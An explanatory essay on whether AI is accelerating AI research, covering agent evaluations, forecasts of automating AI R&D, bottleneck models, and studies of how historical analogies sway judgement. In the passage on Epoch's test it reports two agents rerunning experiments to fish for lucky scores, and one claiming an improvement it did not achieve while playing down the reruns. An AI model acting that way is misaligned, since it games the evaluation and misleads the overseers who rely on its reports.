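Surveys of researchers do not reliably show how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic staff had earlier put their productivity gain at around four times, and METR found a figure closer to two, but both estimates came with strong cautions (METR, 2026). Anthropic's staff were also merging eight times as many lines of code, though more code need not mean more discoveries. Such estimates have been wrong about both the size and the direction of the effect. According to a METR (2026) progress report, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced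 programmers down, while newer ones speed them up.

### When agents do the whole project

If AI is already doubling the speed of research at one company, it is surprising how badly agents do when they work alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers, which the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared each model's improvement over a strong existing method with the human method's improvement.

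GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human gain on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. Over similar training times, it achieved 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it had.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Staff at a laboratory that used such agents would have to check everything the agents reported, which would cancel part of the saving.

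Two newer models did not fully match the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human research ideas fail. A typical human team with the same chips and no hint might also have achieved little. But tests with other designs give similar results. The FrontierML benchmark sets 25 machine-learning research problems and gives agents 12 hours and powerful chips to design their own experiments. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, reported in July 2026 that agents had done all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that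 the original researchers had reviewed both results and rejected them.

The Kirgis result suggests how agents that fail when working alone could still speed up a laboratory. Engineering takes up a large part of AI research, so a researcher who chooses the question, rejects bad results and leaves the coding to agents may run far more experiments. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents finish unaided rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The laboratories also use stronger models than outsiders can test. Neither point proves METR's estimate, but it could still be right even though agents fail when working alone.

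### From proofs to experiments, factories and trials

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI. A proof needs no laboratory, and a program such as Lean can check one within minutes, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Chemists, by contrast, have to wait for reactions, and drug companies have to wait to see whether patients recover.

The record of public discoveries up to August 2026 partly fits this difference. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in slope in many series of discoveries, taking January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might become visible. According to the summary quoted by Human Progress, discoveries of software security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but improvements to algorithms had not accelerated dramatically. Security flaws and proofs are easy to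 confirm once found. Algorithms don't fit this explanation well, because a computer can test many of them quickly too. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Companies may also keep their best discoveries secret.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found little sign of faster discovery across academic papers as a whole by June 2026. Researchers were posting more papers, but the papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems. Output per author had risen since ChatGPT's release mostly because more people were sharing credit for each paper. Counting results is a crude way to measure science, since one theorem can matter more than a thousand others. Brand's data also end before the proofs of autumn 2026.

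Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects the remaining obstacles to be specialist know-how, working pipelines and experiments, according to 虎嗅网. AI can help by choosing better experiments, even if each one takes as long as before. Suppose a materials laboratory normally tries 100 alloys, one a month, before it finds a good one. If AI narrows the list to 25, the search becomes four times shorter, taking about two years instead of more than eight. But a three-year safety trial at the end would still take three years, whichever alloy the laboratory chose.

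AI research falls between these cases. Its experiments need expensive chips, but they usually finish in hours or weeks, and nobody needs a regulator's permission to change a training method. AI could therefore speed up its own development years before it speeds up medicine or manufacturing, so a forecast for AI development does not apply to those fields.

### What forecasters expect

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually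 all tasks before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported that month in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd thought that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But by November he was extrapolating Anthropic's data to near-full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A simple model from February 2026, listed among METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI research would be 99 per cent automated in about 2032.

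Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They answered in autumn 2023, before there were reasoning models and useful agents.

| Who | When | Forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI able to replace the best AI researchers, likely in 2027 | Even odds by 2029 at the earliest |
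| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI in about 2028 | 2031 |
| Todd | November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research, plausibly by the end of 2027 | No large acceleration |
| METR's simple model | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research in about 2032 | – |
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Even odds by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task | 2060, a year before |
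| The same researchers | Autumn 2023 | Even odds by 2116 that machines could fully automate every occupation | 2164, a year before |

The last two rows are a reason to be wary of any single headline date. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the same survey produced dates 69 years apart, depending on whether it asked about tasks or occupations. Many respondents had probably not worked out a consistent view, and their answers reflect the wording of the question as much as their expectations about AI.

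Economists have usually expected far less change. The experts in the survey Tom Davidson cited thought growth of 5 per cent a year very unlikely, but nobody had asked them about advanced AI. The economists and AI researchers who signed the July 2026 warning gave no probabilities, so their statement can't show how far opinion has moved.

Research has not yet been automated, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it, but recent forecasts of the steps towards it have tended to be too slow. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimates an almost twofold speed-up at Anthropic. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked, in effect, whether progress would run at three times its 2018–2024 pace for some two-year period before 2029, a higher threshold that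 Anthropic has not reached.

The November forecasts are also less independent than they look. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research, and METR's report on Anthropic had come out five days earlier. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of Anthropic's progress, several forecasts lose their main evidence at once.

### Why the dates are so far apart

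A doubling in the rate of AI progress would mean that AI had sped up researchers by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

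Improving methods in turn takes both researchers' time and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers must then work nine times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast. She estimates that the required speedup in researchers' work was about four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and is perhaps ten times now, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

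Her result depends on how well fast researchers can make up for scarce chips. The table compares her assumption with the harsher weak-link rule that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use for the whole economy, in which neither input produces much without the other.

| Researchers' speed | Pace of new methods, Cotra's assumption | Pace of new methods, weak-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
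| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

*Chips for experiments grow at their old rate in both cases. The weak-link column is the harmonic mean of the two inputs.*

Under the weak-link rule, even infinitely fast researchers could not quite double the pace of discovery. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration, methods there are improving about 2.4 times as fast because of AI, which is more than the rule allows. So METR's estimate, if it holds up, is evidence against the most severe bottleneck in AI research, but not evidence about bottlenecks elsewhere, such as in a hospital or a steelworks.

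People who expect full automation of AI research in 2027 also assume that the gains compound, with each better model speeding up work on the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But under the same argument, ideas get harder to find while a company hires people at roughly the old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at double its former speed. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, among other parts.

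Data could be one of them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If that also holds for the largest models, agents that can find, filter or write good training data would matter more than agents that only invent new designs.

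Someone can expect AI to take over AI research by 2028 and still expect national output to grow by only 2 or 3 per cent that year. The fast forecasts concern work that a few thousand people do on computers, whereas most jobs also depend on customers, equipment, rules and other people's habits. For other workers, the time left to adjust is the gap between AI taking over AI research and AI changing their own jobs. That gap could be long if experiments and reorganisation stay slow. If the same systems quickly learn to manage both, it could be much shorter than the decades it usually takes for one generation to move into different work from the last.

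## Studies of how historical analogies shape judgement

Few people read the data and models behind AI forecasts, but many more hear that AI is like fire or the Industrial Revolution and draw their own conclusions about how soon it will affect them. Psychologists have a good account of which conclusions an analogy can support, but their experiments on whether analogies change people's minds have had mixed results.

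### What an analogy carries over

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Gentner argues that people understand an analogy by carrying relations, rather than attributes, from a familiar case to a new one. An attribute describes one thing, such as the sun being yellow, while a relation connects two or more things, such as a planet revolving around the sun. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

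How good an analogy is depends little on how alike the things compared are overall. "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 200 is much further from 3 than 2 is, because both repeat the same relation, doubling.

People also prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system. The sun is both heavier and hotter than the planets, but people comparing the solar system to an atom apply only "heavier" to the nucleus, because mass, unlike heat, helps determine what revolves around what.

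Gentner classes "large" as an attribute, even though it implies a comparison with other things of the same kind. "Important" works the same way, so accepting that AI is as important as fire does not by itself give a person reason to believe anything about how fast AI will change things. To reach a conclusion about speed, the speaker has to name a cause, as in "Electricity raised productivity slowly because owners had to rebuild their factories." Applied to AI, this explanation implies that productivity will rise slowly if companies have to reorganise before they benefit from it.

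In a later summary of the research, Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, warns that inferences like this prediction are "not guaranteed to be correct". The parts of the two cases have to correspond consistently, and the inference must not contradict what people already know about the new case. The comparison with electricity has a problem here, because AI, unlike an electric motor, can do part of the reorganising. Gentner notes that people tend to notice such differences, between parts that play the same role, when they compare two cases closely, so a detailed analogy can be useful even where it fails.

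People often miss the most useful precedent because they look for surface likeness. In one study that Gentner describes, participants who had seen a film had to argue persuasively about a situation with the same underlying plot. Seventy per cent used the film as an analogy when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30 per cent did when it didn't. AI is a machine, so people think of earlier machines. The sudden arrival of many low-paid workers might be a closer match for AI's effect on wages, but fewer people are likely to think of that comparison.

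### Whether metaphors change opinions

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting it, with identical crime figures. Among those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed tougher enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the crime figures.

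The metaphor seems to have worked by shaping how people read the rest of the report, since it made no difference when it came at the end instead of the beginning. In another version, participants chose which part of the problem to investigate. Among those who had read "beast", 40 per cent chose policing or prisons, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read "virus".

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) noted that these tests had no neutral version for comparison. They added one that called crime a "problem" and ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The metaphor had no effect in any of them. In the two experiments that asked for people's views before and after reading the report, people shifted towards enforcement whichever version they read. That shift is hard to interpret because the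 first question was about large cities in general and the second was about the city in the report.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, blamed one of the answer options. Their 2015 paper, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found that people had come to see neighbourhood watch schemes as social reform, although both teams had counted them as enforcement. When they recoded that answer, they found a small effect in data that included some of the Dutch team's. They also ran a new test without the disputed answer. The table includes their earlier follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*.

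| Test | People | After "beast" | After "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, one metaphorical word | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* | 939 | 42% | 31% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, pooled data with one answer recoded | 876 | 34% | 30% |
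| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, only two answers on offer | 521 | 61% | 53% |

*Share of people who favoured enforcement. The figures for Steen and colleagues are first choices and leave out the 329 people who read the neutral version, of whom 56 per cent favoured enforcement.*

Recoding answers after a failed replication is risky, because researchers can often find some coding that produces the effect. The test with only two answers is better evidence, but its effect is less than half the size of the original. In 2011, the pair had reported that a metaphor could make a bigger difference to people's answers than their political party did. In the 2015 test, Republicans were 22 percentage points more likely than Democrats to favour enforcement, almost three times the gap between the two metaphors.

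Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the study in German with 115 participants, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They found the expected effect after leaving out the quarter of answers that proposed reform and enforcement equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had done, the difference was not statistically significant.

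Reviews of many experiments suggest that metaphors persuade people, but usually not by much. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* reports an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude, so metaphor accounted for about half a per cent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor for a familiar subject and introduced it early. For political messages, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) reports larger effects in studies that treated metaphors as whole concepts than in studies that treated them as single words.

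The comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution is familiar, so hearing it once more probably changes few minds. But most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single reading, so they can't show how years of repetition affect investors or officials.

Metaphors for AI can also backfire. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what seemed to be a chatbot but was actually a person. The researchers varied only the metaphor they used to introduce it. People rated the chatbot more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence than when it suggested high competence, presumably because the chatbot exceeded their expectations. If people react to AI in general as they did to this chatbot, a company that compares AI with fire may leave users disappointed with a useful product.

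### Listing likenesses and differences

Analogies may matter more to policymakers, who have to fit a new technology into existing laws. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in his 2023 review *AI is Like…* and argued that they influence the policies governments consider and how courts apply old rules.

The choice of analogy can change which policies an author recommends. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) recommends independent audits and export controls when he compares AI with nuclear technology, and retraining, wage insurance and competition policy when he compares it with the Industrial Revolution. He expects wide public access, a few dominant producers and more threats to privacy when he compares it with personal computers and the internet. He thinks these comparisons complement each other, which is reasonable for a technology with so many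 uses. But he also concludes from the industrial comparison that "short-run shocks are inevitable", which no analogy can establish.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, advised decision-makers to separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume before relying on a precedent. Decision-makers should then list how the two cases are alike and how they differ. One example is the American government's response to swine flu in 1976. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic because the virus seemed related and had killed a young soldier, but it had not spread beyond his army base. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and no epidemic occurred.

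The table applies the method to AI and the Industrial Revolution.

| Likeness | Difference | How certain the difference is |
|---|---|---|
| Firms have to reorganise before the technology pays off | AI agents can do part of that work | Known for software, unclear for the rest |
| The technology needs expensive equipment | Most users reach AI through devices and networks they already have | Known |
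| It may change how people invent things | AI can help to design its successors, which steam engines could not | Known, but the size of the effect is unclear |
| Machines take over tasks from people | AI may also learn the new tasks that appear | Presumed |
| Employers can use it to replace workers | Workers in democracies can vote, and most can join legal unions and claim benefits | Known, but the effect on pay is unclear |

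The first three differences are reasons to expect AI to move faster than steam did, but they don't show how much faster. Counting the rows would not help either, because one difference can outweigh all the similarities. The least certain difference in the table, and the most important for jobs, is whether AI can learn new tasks as they appear.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

In November 2026, two writers drew opposite lessons from the history of technology in articles published within four days of each other. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history "a helpful guide" and concludes that technology makes lives better. Arnold Carton, a retired information technology teacher, was much gloomier in *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels' Pause* (2026), published by Slugger O'Toole. He had heard reassurances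 on a BBC programme that the Industrial Revolution brought growth rather than unemployment, and he replied with Robert Allen's figures for Engels' pause.

Allen's wage figures can support either lesson, depending on where the writer stops. If real wages rose by 12 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and by another 123 per cent over the next sixty years, the total gain by 1900 was

1.12 × 2.23 − 1 ≈ 150 per cent.

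The record therefore supports both optimists and pessimists, since wages more than doubled, but only after hardly changing for two generations. A person who began work in 1780 experienced only the period of flat wages. Carton's version is also near the pessimistic end of the estimates, since Nicholas Crafts's revised figures show a much smaller gap between output and pay.

Carton also uses a more recent precedent, the fall in British factory employment from 6.8 million in 1980 to 4.1 million in 2000. A study he cites found that manufacturing output grew over the same period. He acknowledges that foreign competition caused some of the losses, so the case does not isolate the effect of machines. But Britain by then had universal suffrage and a welfare state, which makes this case a better guide than the 1820s to how a modern government might respond.

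The *Financial Times* columnist Sarah O'Connor doubts that wage records can settle the dispute at all. People often argue about the past as a substitute for arguing about the future, writes O'Connor (2026), in *لماذا يتواصل الجدل حتى الآن حول فوائد ومضار الثورة الصناعية؟* ("Why does the debate over the benefits and harms of the Industrial Revolution continue?"), the Arabic edition of her June column. She gives several reasons to look elsewhere:

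- The data for the period are patchy and unreliable.
- Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave in the same way now.
- Some of the fiercest conflicts were about health, working hours, child labour and independence, which a cost-of-living index leaves out.

Her point about institutions is the strongest, and it weakens both Carton's warning and Schlott's reassurance. Voters who can punish a government might shorten a pause in wage growth, but Britain's later gains depended partly on political reforms that nobody could have taken for granted in 1800.

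O'Connor passes on a suggestion from Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, to read novels of the time, such as Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*. Novels can convey how workers felt about machines and why people invested in them, but they are poor evidence of how many workers were affected, because novelists choose characters who are interesting. Historical research can cover both people's experiences and the numbers affected, as in Benjamin Schneider's study of hand spinners, which O'Connor also recommends.

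### What speakers gain from grand comparisons

A company that sells AI benefits if investors think of it as the next steam engine. Suppose investors see a 5 per cent chance that a company will eventually be worth $2 trillion. That chance is worth about $100 billion to them, before allowing for risk and delay, even if the company has no profits today. Carton, who used to buy computers for a school, advises treating such promises like any salesman's.

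Frightening comparisons can be profitable too. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, argues that people in the industry issue warnings whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. The software engineer Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, suspects instead that a handful of companies are using fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. If either is right, a warning from the head of an AI company is weak evidence that the speaker is disinterested.

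The critics' suspicion does not fit everyone who makes these comparisons. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which gave him less to gain from the company's success. Holden Karnofsky wrote his definition of transformative AI for a grant-making organisation, and used it to explain why reducing the risks deserved more funding. Demis Hassabis is a harder case. He leads a company that would benefit from excitement about AI, but he has also called for urgent action on its risks. He may sincerely believe that the technology is momentous and that his company should build it.

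Asking what a speaker would lose by being wrong is more useful than asking whether the speaker is sincere, because sincerity doesn't make a forecast accurate and a salesman can be right. Sundar Pichai risks nothing by comparing AI with fire, since he attaches no date to the comparison. Demis Hassabis has put his reputation at some risk by naming a decade.

### Inventions that disappointed

People compare AI with fire, the wheel, steam and electricity, all of which succeeded. They seldom mention inventions that attracted similar claims and disappointed. In 2001, Dean Kamen said his electric scooter, the Segway, would "be to the car what the car was to the horse and buggy". It did not replace the car, and production of the original model ended in 2020. In 1954, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power works,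 but it now supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity.

Leaving out inventions that fell short of predictions makes success look more likely than it is. Suppose people predicted that 50 inventions would be revolutionary, and five were. Anyone who remembers only those five will find every precedent encouraging, although the success rate is 10 per cent. The actual rate is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of failed predictions.

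Drawing analogies from successful technologies also affects judgements about speed. Electricity took forty years to transform American factories, so people sometimes treat AI's small effect on productivity as a sign that a boom is coming. Technologies that never produce a boom also start with small effects, so a slow start is evidence of a coming boom only if it is more common among technologies that eventually succeed than among those that fail.

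Most working-age Americans already use AI, which was never true of the Segway, so its record should be compared with those of other widely adopted technologies. These include electricity, but also television, which changed how people spent their evenings without causing a comparable surge in productivity.

The choice of examples can make past upheavals look more manageable, as well as more successful, than they were. Makrehchi lists seven major changes, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed such shocks into new institutions. One of his examples is the exchange of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492, which Spain absorbed but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive.
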